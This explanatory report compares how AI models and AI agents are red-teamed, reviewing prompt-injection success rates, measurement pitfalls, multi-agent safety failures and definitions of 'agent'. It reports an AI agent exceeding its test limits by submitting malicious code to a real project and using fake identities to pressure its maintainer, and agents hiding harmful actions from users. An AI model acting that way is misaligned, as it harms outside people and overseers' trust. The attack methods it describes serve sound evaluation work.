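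The numbers in this example are invented. Testers type hostile requests into the bare model (configuration A) and get forbidden text in 20% of attempts. The shop adds a filter that stops 90% of such text, so the chatbot (configuration B) gives forbidden text in 0.20 × 0.10 = 2% of attempts.

This calculation works only if the filter stops 90% of the abusive text that attackers get out of this model. The filter might stop nearly all ordinary abuse but miss abuse written in code. An attacker who notices this will ask for code every time, and the chatbot's rate will be closer to 20% than to 2%.

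Testers of the refund agent (configuration C) hide an instruction in a supplier's product sheet, and the agent obeys it in 5% of attempts. The attacker gets another attempt whenever a customer asks about that product. Over 25 independent attempts, the chance of at least one improper refund is 1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁵, or about 72%.

| Configuration | What the testers count | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
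| A | Forbidden text from the model | 20% per attempt |
| B | Forbidden text that reaches the customer | 2% per attempt |
| C | A refund that a planted instruction triggers | 5% per attempt, 72% over 25 attempts |

Neither the 5% nor the 72% is much evidence of whether the agent is safer than the bare model, because A and C fail in different ways. A vendor could still quote the 5% to argue that the agent is safer, and a critic could quote the 72% to argue that it is less safe.

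For the same reason, nobody could have derived the 5% from the 20%. A model's willingness to write abuse is a poor predictor of whether it will follow instructions planted in a document. A refund request contains no forbidden text, and issuing refunds is the assistant's job, so nothing in the request would trigger the filter. The 5% also depends on what the payment service checks, and configuration A has no payment service. An agent built on a model with the same 20% result might never follow planted instructions, or might usually follow them.

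The 72% figure is based on treating the attempts as independent, with each having a 5% chance of success whatever happened before. Suppose instead that the attacker has twenty lines to plant, one that always works and nineteen that never do. A line picked at random still works 5% of the time. An attacker who picks one line at random and repeats it 25 times has only a 5% chance of ever succeeding, while an attacker who tries each line in turn is certain to succeed by the twentieth attempt.

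### The same attack 25 times

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) reports measured results for repeated attempts. CAISI tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a testing framework that simulates office work, travel, messaging and banking. In each scenario, the agent encounters an indirect prompt injection while working on an ordinary task. The hijacking counts as successful if the agent completes the attacker's task.

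CAISI examined five attack tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate with 25 attempts would have been almost 100%. It was probably lower because some attacks worked nearly every time and others hardly ever did.

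The averages also don't show which tasks succeeded. The agent often ran a malicious script, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer, but it seldom finished stealing files. A red team at the shop should therefore report improper refunds separately from harmless tricks, such as getting the assistant to end its replies with a joke.

The choice of attack made an even bigger difference than repetition. Working with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, CAISI developed new attacks on one set of office tasks and tried them on others. The best existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the best new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which CAISI had not used to develop them.

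The agent didn't change, so the extra 70 percentage points came entirely from the testers' work. This makes results from different levels hard to compare. If one team attacks the shop's model with a free list of old prompts and another spends a week designing attacks on the agent, the agent will probably look worse even if it is no weaker. The model in CAISI's experiment is now two years old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. But an attacker can still tailor attacks to a newer model and repeat them.

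### Typed attacks and planted ones

Two large public competitions provide more evidence about agents. In the first, Gray Swan and UK AISI invited people to attack 22 models acting as agents, with simulated tools, in 44 scenarios. Nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts in March and April 2025. They could type an attack into the chat or plant it in data that the agent would read. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the success rates for both types of attack.

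| Aim of the attack | Typed into the chat | Planted in data |
|---|---|---|
| Leak confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Adopt a conflicting objective | 7.0% | No figure |
| Produce prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Take a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Prohibited actions would look like the smallest of the four problems to testers who only typed into the chat, but the largest to those who planted instructions. All the targets were agents, so the results don't directly compare a model with an agent. But a bare model reads no documents, so testing configuration A would at best produce results like those in the first column. The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, because participants chose what to attack and may have planted instructions mainly where that was easy.

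*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a successor competition devoted to planted instructions, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Every model failed at least once, and attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The organisers put most of the models into three kinds of agent. Attacks succeeded most often on agents that call tools, like the shop's (4.8% of attempts), followed by agents that operate a computer through its screen (3.1%) and agents that write code (2.5%). But attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded more often when it operated a computer (16.2%) than when it called tools (8.9%), and the same was true of Opus 4.5 (1.1% against 0.6%). Because the order changes from model to model, a result for one kind of agent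 can't be converted into a result for another by a fixed factor.

Results also depend on what counts as a successful attack. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent both took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and hid it in roughly half of those. The shop loses the money either way, so 16% would be the more relevant figure for the shop.

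Unlike a dishonest supplier, participants could also read the conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as measures of security in real use. The warning is fair, but even a low rate can be serious for an agent that reads thousands of documents a day.

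Changing the model can also make old results misleading. The organisers replayed successful attacks against other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on every other model, whereas none of those that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A red team that developed its attacks on a weak model could therefore wrongly conclude that a stronger one was safe. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also emphasises that tests have to keep adapting to their targets.

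Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times since. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a newer contest offers rewards for planting instructions that work against "production agent harnesses", the scaffolding companies use in their products. Results from that contest should be more informative about finished products than scores from simulated tools.

### When two rates can be compared

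Planted attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time in the 2025 competition, while the most vulnerable model in its successor had a rate of 8.5%. The two competitions used different models and scenarios, and only the second generally required attackers to hide what they had done, so the lower rate doesn't show that agents had become much safer. The competitions also calculated their rates differently. The 2025 paper defines its rate per user session, which gives 12.7% for all attacks, whereas dividing its 62,000 successes by 1.8 million attempts gives about 3.4%.

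In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many comparisons of attack success rates are unsound for reasons like these. They give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two rates must estimate quantities worth comparing. Testers therefore have to specify what counts as success, the range of attackers' goals, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attackers' access and resources. The second, measurement validity, is that each test must accurately measure the quantity it is supposed to measure.

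Their main example of incoherence comes from a study of two ways to make Meta's Llama 2 comply with harmful requests. One method succeeded for 89% of requests and the other for 31%. But the testers generated 392 responses per request with the first method and picked the most promising, while they generated only one with the second. Even if each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful about 98% of the time.

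Chouldechova and colleagues then tried a much simpler attack on a smaller version of Llama 2. They sent each plain harmful request 50 times, with the model set to give more random replies, and got at least one harmful answer for 83% of the requests. Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 more elaborate methods. The two studies judged success differently, so these figures aren't strictly comparable either, but they suggest that much of the elaborate method's success could have come from repetition.

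The term "attack success rate" is ambiguous. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that it usually measures the share of goals that attackers reach rather than the share of attacks that work. In the invented example, the agent's 5% is the share of attacks that work, and its 72% is how often the attacker eventually gets a refund. A vendor could report either figure as the attack success rate.

Measurement can go wrong even when the quantities match. Testers often use another AI model to judge whether an attack worked, and such judges make mistakes. If the true success rate is α, the expected reported rate is

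(share of real successes the judge recognises) × α + (share of failures it wrongly counts as successes) × (1 − α).

Suppose half the attacks on each of two systems actually succeed. On the first system, the judge recognises 90% of the successes but counts 30% of the failures as successes, so the reported success rate is 60%. On the second, it recognises 76% of the successes and counts 16% of the failures as successes, so the reported rate is 46%. The first system looks clearly worse, even though the judge is right 80% of the time on both.

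This problem probably gets worse when testers compare levels. In configuration A, whether text is abusive is a judgment that people may dispute. In C, the payment records show whether a refund went out. Part of any difference between the two rates could therefore come from how the results are judged.

By these standards, the shop can compare A with B if its testers use the same requests, the same number of attempts and the same definition of forbidden text. The difference then measures the effect of the filter and the rest of the chatbot. The shop can compare B with C in the same way to see whether adding the refund tool makes forbidden text more common. It can't compare A with C on refunds, because A can't issue any.

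A single successful attack is still just as informative, since one refund to a fraudster proves that the weakness exists. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that only looks for examples of failure. The conditions apply to claims that one system is safer than another, which vendors often make.

### From one agent to nine

In configuration D, a second agent has to approve each refund. Adding agents can make the result worse even without an attack. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine on the same tasks, using the same model. The team had an agent acting as project manager, which divided the work among eight programmer agents that could not message one another.

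One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating a patient cost $4,000 while discharging one cost $500. Meeting the 95% target meant catching at least 27 cases, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. The agents had to decide which goal mattered more.

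Teams of agents tended to sacrifice patient welfare, and their software caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, and about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the *smallest* gap, 3 points. The other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. So a good result for one agent doesn't predict a good result for a team, and a team that does well on one task may do badly on another.

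Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had a model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it harmed patients and tried to fix it. Teams of nine running Mythos Preview did these things less often than single agents, even though only one member had to do them for the team to be counted. Adjusting for the three behaviours reduced the single agent's average advantage over the team from 24 points to 4.

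That is good evidence for the explanation on this task, but not proof, because the researchers didn't assign the behaviours at random. Something else about a team could have caused both the lack of checking and the poor result. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

The remedies tested are directly relevant to configuration D. Three forms of review, including one in which the manager had to approve each piece of work, didn't reliably close the gap, and telling reviewers to concentrate on safety didn't reliably help either. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole product, with the power to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. This still left an 8-point gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task.

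At the shop, an approving agent that only checks whether a refund request is complete would resemble the unsuccessful reviewers. One that can look up the order and stop the payment is more likely to work, especially if its instructions make it responsible for the outcome. All five models were Anthropic's, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

No adversary took part in the experiments. In a third task, writing consulting proposals, Srinivasan and colleagues used what they call "redteam" prompts, but only to tell the agents to put business first. A red team that defined its work as imitating attackers could therefore test every agent at the shop and still miss this kind of failure.

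### What the July 2026 test covered

In July 2026, UK AISI asked agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

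The target was an agent with tools, but not one that anyone could buy. UK AISI had deliberately left the internet on and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. Unlike OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident, these agents hadn't broken out of a sealed environment. The set-up made sense for measuring maximum ability, apart from the lack of live monitoring. The results are weaker evidence of how Mythos 5 would behave with its usual safeguards, because these runs don't show which actions the filters would have stopped.

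Other parts of the system also contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the written instructions led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable by permitted means. The instructions also didn't forbid using the internet against real people. However, UK AISI says that agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the mistake can't fully explain the misbehavior.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) agrees about the set-up and stresses that the test ran without the safeguards used on the company's generally available models, such as Fable 5. It still calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", so it doesn't treat the configuration as an excuse. Anthropic counts nine bad runs out of the 43 with Mythos 5 (21%), while UK AISI counts ten out of 122 (8%). Both rates are correct, but they measure different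 things.

Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often this would happen again, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. It also left accounts that later agents found and used. UK AISI was assessing independent agents at the same time, and some of them ended up working as a loose multi-agent system.

UK AISI later examined the model separately from the containment failures by replaying the test in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated too, but gave invalid grounds for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper concludes that evaluators should treat such behaviour as important evidence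 of a fault in the model, even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

That seems right for the original incident, where the maintainer was real. The replays are harder to interpret because the model's conclusion in them was true, though its reasons were bad. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised they were being tested. The shop would face the same uncertainty if its assistant behaved well on a staging copy with a dummy payment service.

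## Where the definitions differ, and why

Nearly every body that defines "AI agent" would count the shop's refund assistant (configuration C) as one. The main disagreements are over whether the retrieval chatbot (B) is an agent and whether "agentic AI" needs more than one agent. Both disagreements can change what a vendor means by a red-teaming claim, though many other differences in wording would not affect a tester's work.

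### MLCommons and its "system under test"

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, calls whatever it tests a "system under test". OECD's *AILuminate benchmark v1.0*, a catalogue entry on the consortium's safety benchmark, says the benchmark applies to both bare models and systems with filters. An AILuminate score may therefore describe either.

*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) extends the benchmark to cover attacks. It also uses the term "systems under test", but its draft release covers only models with downloadable weights. Its main measure is the "resilience gap", the share of safe replies to ordinary prompts minus the share under attack. A model that replies safely 90% of the time normally and 70% under attack would have a gap of 20 percentage points.

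Goel and colleagues define a jailbreak as user input meant to get past safety limits. They treat prompt injection as a broader category that also includes attacks hidden in retrieved text. A jailbreak score therefore wouldn't measure whether the shop's assistant follows an instruction planted in a supplier's product sheet.

For agents, MLCommons (2025) asked experts to imagine deciding whether to launch a product that could place an order or issue a refund. Such a product is close to configuration C. *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a series of benchmarks for these products. It uses the World Economic Forum's definition, in which an agent responds autonomously to inputs and its environment, makes complex decisions and changes the environment.

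Security comes late on this ladder. Earlier levels cover whether the agent can do its task, stays within it, protects confidential information, obeys the user and copes with unusual circumstances. MLCommons intends to build the benchmark for each level only once some agent has reached the level below, so an agent could pass most of the levels before anyone measures its resistance to attack. One level also conflicts with the borrowed definition. McGregor and colleagues write that a "controlled" system operates "not as an autonomous entity" but as a tool under human direction. Taken literally, this means the refund assistant would stop being an agent when it passed that level, which they presumably didn't intend.

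### The definitions applied to the shop

The table shows how each body's wording applies to the bare model (A), the retrieval chatbot (B), the refund agent (C) and the refund agent with a second agent that approves refunds (D). "Unclear" marks cases that can't be classified from the wording alone.

| Body | Model | System | Agent | Within its red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation | Not defined | B, C, D; A unclear | Not defined | Not defined |
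| EU AI Act | A | B, C, D; A unclear | Not defined; the Commission's description fits C and D, B unclear | The model only, if it has systemic risk |
| Executive Order 14110 | A | A, B, C, D | Not defined | A, B, C, D |
| CAISI's 2026 request | Not defined | Not defined | C and D, though one tool may be too few | Not mentioned |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | A | B, C, D; A unclear | C, D; B unclear | Unclear until ISO/IEC finishes its draft |
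| Japan AI Safety Institute | A | B, C, D | Not defined | B, C, D; A as a first stage |
| OWASP's 2025 guide | A | Unclear | C, D | A, B, C, D |
| Cloud Security Alliance's guide | Not defined | Not defined | Probably C and D; B unclear | C, D |
| Frontier Model Forum | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined | B, C, D; A unclear |
| MLCommons | A | A, B, C, D, as "system under test" | C, D | Not defined; the draft attack benchmark covers A |

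The definitions disagree about configuration A, a rented model, because they differ on whether a model can also be a system. Under the revoked executive order, any software that uses AI counted as a system. The European Commission reasons that an agent is normally a system because it has an interface, which the Act treats as a system component. Configuration A also has an interface, so the same reasoning could make it a system. That probably takes the reasoning too far, because A's interface is for programmers, not for the people who use the finished product.

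### Is a chatbot that reads documents an agent?

It is unclear whether Configuration B counts as agentic AI under the description given by the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The ICO says that connecting a language model to other tools, "including databases", creates what industry calls agentic AI. B seems to qualify because it looks up the returns policy in a database. But the ICO's report concentrates on systems that pursue goals autonomously, and B only answers questions. The ICO also excludes chatbots with no external tools, though this exclusion may not apply to B because it uses a database.

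The definition from Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD, is also hard to apply. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system that "uses language models to meet a goal", which on its own would include B. The paper then lists characteristics such as autonomy, action and planning, which agents have "to a greater or lesser degree". A footnote describes retrieval as one of the foundations of later agentic AI, which suggests B is more a forerunner of agents than an agent.

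Inria, France's national computing research institute, offers a clearer test. Darous (2026), in *Agentic AI*, an article for the French data-protection authority CNIL, quotes Inria as saying that autonomy in action, rather than mere access to information, characterises agentic AI. This test excludes B. Darous also notes that people commonly call even the simplest chatbots "conversational agents", so a vendor might call B an agent without meaning to mislead anyone.

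It also matters what controls the search. In B, ordinary software looks up passages for every question, and the model has no control over this. If the model chose when to search and what to search for, each search would be a function call, which is the European Commission's example of an agent's action. An attacker might then get the model to put a customer's address into a query sent to an outside website. A red team should therefore find out what controls the search, whatever the shop calls the chatbot.

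### One agent or several?

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has the strictest definition of "agentic AI". Its *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* (2025) reserves the term for systems that coordinate several agents, and says that individual agents for tasks such as customer service don't qualify. By that definition, Configuration C is an AI agent but not agentic AI. However, the report's foreword describes agentic AI as systems that decide, act and achieve goals without constant human intervention, which a single agent could do.

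*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compares eleven definitions and frameworks, mostly from public bodies, and finds the same split. A European Commission report on the agentic AI landscape calls agentic AI "a multi-agent system". The definition from New Zealand's business ministry requires only that a system design its own workflow and use available tools.

| Does "agentic AI" need several agents? | Bodies |
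|---|---|
| Yes, or generally | EDPS; the Commission's landscape report; the OECD's working paper |
| No | ICO; AEPD; New Zealand's business ministry; CAISI; the joint guidance that US and allied cybersecurity agencies published in April 2026 |
| Usage varies | The European Commission's help desk |

The AEPD writes of "one or more agents" and the ICO treats combining agents as optional, so Darous overstates the agreement in concluding that institutions generally seem to share the several-agents meaning. CEDPO, a European body for data-protection officers, uses the terms differently again and counts a multi-agent system as one kind of "AI agent".

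Osmond and Jego argue that requiring several agents is a mistake, because a single model running in a loop with permission to change a database can do serious harm, while several models that only exchange messages may do very little. The shop example supports their argument, since C can pay a fraudster, which two chatbots discussing the returns policy can't do. But the number of agents still matters to a red team, because in D the team also has to test the messages between agents.

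### Four explanations

The documents' different purposes are one explanation for these differences, and a good one for many of the missing definitions. The EU AI Act assigns legal duties, and its drafters avoided categories that a new architecture would make obsolete. The Cloud Security Alliance lists attacks, which testers can use without knowing exactly what counts as an agent. Data-protection authorities mainly need to know who is responsible for personal data. The AEPD argues that the basic legal analysis of booking an employee's trip is the same whether an assistant, a travel agency or an AI agent does it.

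Some definitions differ even where the purpose is the same. The EDPS, the AEPD and the ICO all deal with data protection under closely related laws, but only the EDPS's definition requires several agents. Two of the European Commission's own publications also differ on this point.

Osmond and Jego argue that lawyers and officials wrote these definitions without enough help from engineers, and so borrowed words for human thought and mistook the number of agents for what makes a system agentic. However, they don't document who drafted each text. The use of "agentic" to mean having several agents also has a technical source. Inria (2026) quotes it from researchers at Cornell University and the University of the Peloponnese, and the EDPS recommends the 2025 paper by Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee that made this distinction. Darous, who repeats this meaning, is an engineer. ISO/IEC's definition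 of an agent, which technical experts wrote, is broad enough to include a thermostat.

Profession explains more of the disagreement over "red teaming". Sinha and colleagues compared published papers and found that security specialists and AI developers differ in how they carry out red teaming as well as in how they describe it.

The technology also changed while these groups were defining it. ISO/IEC published its definition of an agent four months before ChatGPT appeared. Japan's guide still doesn't define agents, although Japan helped lead an international exercise to test them. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the agents in that exercise as AI systems that can plan, use tools and carry out tasks.

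According to Darous, ChatGPT began in November 2022 as a language model alone. It gained web browsing in March 2023, memory from February 2024 and a standard way to connect to many outside applications in June 2025. In under three years, it went from something like configuration A to something like C without changing its name, so anyone who reads that a tester "red-teamed ChatGPT" needs to know the date of the test to tell which configuration was tested.

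Some of the gap that Osmond and Jego found also comes from the dates of their sources. They used a 2020 document for Singapore and a 2023 framework for NIST, and concluded that NIST treats agents as ordinary AI systems. Two months before their paper, NIST's centre CAISI had published a definition based on scaffolding and tools, the features Osmond and Jego want regulators to focus on.

Timing doesn't explain all the differences, though. The EDPS, the ICO and the AEPD published their reports between November 2025 and February 2026, when they were looking at much the same products. Complaints about the word "agent" are also far older than language models. In 1995, the computer scientists Wooldridge and Jennings warned that it might become a "noise term".

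Finally, sellers can gain from broad labels. The ICO has seen companies call chatbots with no outside tools "AI agents". The EDPS cites a forecast that the market for agentic AI will grow from $3.6 billion in 2024 to nearly $171 billion in 2034, so the label may be worth a lot of money. In an example from Osmond and Jego, the Bank of Singapore credits its tool with "intelligent initiative", although the tool starts work only when an employee uploads documents.

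This explains advertising better than it explains official definitions. Some of the broadest definitions in the first table come from ISO/IEC and a presidential order, and were not written to sell agents. A seller might also prefer a narrow definition. For example, if a customer demanded special tests for "agentic AI", the vendor of a single refund agent could cite the EDPS and say the requirement didn't apply.

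Purpose and timing together explain most of the missing definitions, but not why the bodies differ on multiple agents. That difference most likely arose because some bodies adopted the 2025 paper's distinction and others didn't.

### Has "agent" lost its use?

Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, argues that researchers now use "agent" for things too different to compare. Of two papers on "agents" at one AI conference, one was about language models that make medical decisions together, and the other was about programs that learn to play hide and seek. Benchmarks have the same problem, because each measures its makers' own idea of an agent.

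Bent proposes three minimum requirements:

- The system has a lasting, measurable effect on its environment.
- It pursues goals that adapt to the environment, through planning in several steps.
- It keeps track of the state of its environment, and this awareness persists between interactions.

Systems that pass are then rated on five scales, including autonomy and learning. A robot vacuum cleaner passes and a simple chatbot fails. A language model with tools may pass or fail, depending on how its developers built it.

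The first table only partly supports Bent's diagnosis. B is disputed, but the bodies that define an agent largely agree on C. Wording has also begun to converge since Bent wrote. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA reused most of CAISI's definition. "Beyond utility" is therefore too strong for official documents, though it may be fair for advertisements.

The proposed threshold is also a poor guide to what needs red teaming. If the shop's assistant forgets each customer when the chat ends, it may fail the third requirement, even though it can still pay a fraudster. The vacuum cleaner would still count as an agent. Bent mainly wanted to make research and evaluation clearer, and the five scales could help with that. They would also give a tester more information than the threshold does, because they describe how much a system can do without supervision.

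### Does red teaming neglect the wider system?

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teaming focuses on flaws in models and overlooks how models interact with software, users and organisations. They propose "micro-level" red teaming for the model and "macro-level" red teaming for the system, over seven stages from the first idea to retirement. At the shop, a macro-level team would begin by asking whether refunds need AI and finish by checking what happens to customers' data when the shop retires the assistant.

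The criticism that red teaming focuses too narrowly on models fits the law and much published testing better than it fits current guidance. The EU's only explicit duty of adversarial testing concerns models, MLCommons' draft attack benchmark covers only models, and Singapore's proposal for an ISO/IEC document limits red teaming to prompts. But the Japan AI Safety Institute, OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance all tell testers to look beyond the model, as Microsoft's red team did.

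How far the diagnosis holds also depends on what "system" means. Majumdar and colleagues group products such as ChatGPT and Claude with models when they criticise a narrow focus, so they might find even a test of a finished chatbot with all its filters too narrow. Their broader sense of "system" includes the company's incentives and its decision to build the product. By that standard most of the guides are still narrow, although ISO/IEC's unfinished draft is meant to cover an AI system's whole life cycle. Majumdar and colleagues concede that cybersecurity methods may not transfer fully to AI, whose behaviour is probabilistic.

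### Which differences change the test

To see whether a difference matters, imagine giving two testers the same refund assistant and two different definitions. If they would do the same things, the difference is only verbal. These differences would send them in different directions:

- **What "system" includes.** One tester could attack the bare model and report on a "system under test". A tester following the Japanese guide would trace an attack from the product sheet to the payment.
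- **Where an attack can come from.** A jailbreak test covers what users type and leaves out instructions planted in documents.
- **Whether there must be an adversary.** If so, the testers may overlook mistakes that harm honest customers.
- **Whether staff are part of the target.** The Japanese definition includes the people who respond to an attack.
- **How long the test lasts.** *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts asking whether a model's output is correct with asking whether an agent behaved correctly over time. An assistant that refuses a fraudster on Monday may pay on Thursday.

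Other differences are only in wording, and testers would attack the same refund tool whichever words were used. One example is the US agencies' switch from "AI agents" to "SI agents". Words such as "reasoning" and "deciding" matter less to testers than Osmond and Jego fear they do to regulators. Their own proposed definition describes agents as "perceiving context" and "planning", so such words are evidently hard to avoid. The ICO uses the word "agency" but also says that agents won't have intent in the next two to five years and that organisations remain responsible for what they do with personal data.

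"Learning" is an exception. Some definitions say that agents learn from experience, which could lead a tester to look for corrupted training data. The AEPD explains that an agent's learning doesn't involve retraining its language model. Osmond and Jego add that what looks like learning is usually stored text that the software feeds back to the model. The tester should therefore look for false text stored in the agent's memory.

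Osmond and Jego also object to describing autonomy in levels, because an agent differs from a chatbot in structure, with software that runs the model in a loop and carries out the model's requests. They are right about the step from B to C, but within C the level of autonomy still changes what testers have to attack.

The disagreement over whether agentic AI means one agent or several is only about wording if the report names the configuration tested. But if a contract requires only a red-team test of the vendor's "agentic AI", testing C would be enough under CAISI's definition, while under the EDPS's definition the testers would have to attack several agents working together.

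## What harmonising the definitions would involve

If a contract requires a red-team test of "agentic AI" and the two sides disagree about what that means, a definition shared by all the standards bodies would help. A table that maps each term in one framework to its nearest equivalent in another (a crosswalk) would help too. The vendor could also attach a scope statement to its report, listing exactly what the testers attacked.

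A shared definition would be the most useful option for laws and contracts, but it needs the most agreement. A crosswalk needs only a careful author, and it helps readers compare two reports that follow different guides. Of the three, only a scope statement would let the shop know whether the refund limit was on during the test. A single vendor could also adopt one immediately, so it is probably the best place to start.

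### Drafting a definition of an agent

Terminologists usually settle the concepts before the wording. They decide how the concepts relate, choose the features that distinguish each one from similar concepts, and then test those distinctions on borderline cases.

It is fairly clear that a model is part of an AI system and that an agent is a kind of AI system, so a definition of "agent" can begin "an AI system". Any disagreement about what an AI system is then affects the definition of an agent too. For example, FAME's *Artificial intelligence system* (2025), an entry in a taxonomy for automated driving, repeats ISO/IEC's phrase "human-defined objectives", while the OECD also allows implicit objectives. Whoever drafts the agent definition has to say whether it uses the ISO/IEC or the OECD definition of an AI system.

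An agent's neighbours are the bare model (configuration A), the chatbot that reads documents (B) and ordinary automation. A useful feature is one that every agent has and these lack. Having a goal doesn't work, because the chatbot's goal is to answer customers. Acting without approval doesn't work either, because the shop could then turn the same software into an agent and back by changing one setting. Tools look more promising, so a first draft might be:

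> An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal.

Configuration B exposes the problem with this draft. Its software searches the shop's documents for every question, and many people would call a search function a tool. The difference from the refund assistant (C) is that the model in B doesn't control the search. A second draft makes this explicit:

> An AI agent is an AI system in which a model selects actions and software carries them out through tools.

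A model "selects" an action here if its output names the action. A forecast that the shop will sell 300 kettles does not name an action, even if a programmer's rule then turns the forecast into an order.

| Case | Who or what selects the action | Agent? |
|---|---|---|
| A, if the host runs a web search whenever the model requests one | The model | Yes, even if the host sells it as a "model" |
| B, as the shop built it | Ordinary software, which searches every time | No |
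| B, if the model decides when to search and for what | The model | Yes |
| C, with refunds going out at once | The model | Yes |
| C, with staff approving each refund | The model, though a person can stop it | Yes |
| An assistant that only advises staff | Staff, who issue the refund themselves | No |
| A program that reorders kettles when a forecast passes a threshold | A programmer's rule | No |
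| A thermostat whose trained model switches on the heating | The model | Yes |

The second draft separates B from C regardless of the approval setting, but it also includes the thermostat, which is awkward. Requiring a generative model, as CAISI (the US centre for AI standards) did in its 2026 request, would exclude the thermostat but tie the definition to current technology. Including the thermostat seems the smaller mistake, since a red team can quickly dismiss it.

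The version of B in which the model controls the search is harder to classify. The French institute Inria would not count access to information as agentic, and CAISI's request leaves out agents that can't change anything outside themselves. The draft includes this version because a model that writes its own search queries could leak a customer's address in one. Someone concerned only with payments could reasonably exclude it, so the drafters have to decide which cases the definition should cover.

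Agreement would also require ISO/IEC to narrow its definition of an agent. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) would probably have to stop reserving "agentic AI" for several co-ordinated agents and call that arrangement a "multi-agent system" instead.

### The EU-US list

The closest precedent is the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*. The council was a forum for co-ordinating trade and technology policy, and its experts published a first edition of 65 terms in 2023. They asked whether each term was essential to understanding a risk-based approach to AI, and whether defining it would advance EU-US co-operation. They then compared existing EU and US definitions and adopted one, combined them or wrote a new one.

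The entry for "model" shows how combining definitions can go wrong. The American source defined a model as a function that takes features as input and predicts labels. The European source described the stages of building one, such as collecting data and training. The experts joined the two, so the entry defined a model as a function in one sentence and described the process of building one in the next, without relating models to systems in either.

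The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council corrected this in April 2024, when its second edition called a model a "core component of an AI system". The entry then describes the model as turning inputs into outputs to perform a core task of the system, such as predicting the next word or selecting a robot's next action.

The first edition also set aside 41 "pending" terms, including "artificial intelligence", "foundation models", "risk" and "harm", because lawmakers or other institutions were still defining them. Setting them aside avoided interfering with legislation, but it left out many of the terms that most needed agreement. Four of the pending terms entered the second edition, including "AI system", for which the experts used the OECD's wording.

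Between the two editions, the experts invited comments for four weeks and received 34 contributions. Nobody commented on 24 of the 65 terms. The experts took this as evidence of an emerging consensus, which is generous, since people may have had no use for those terms. The experts amended 24 other terms and added 13.

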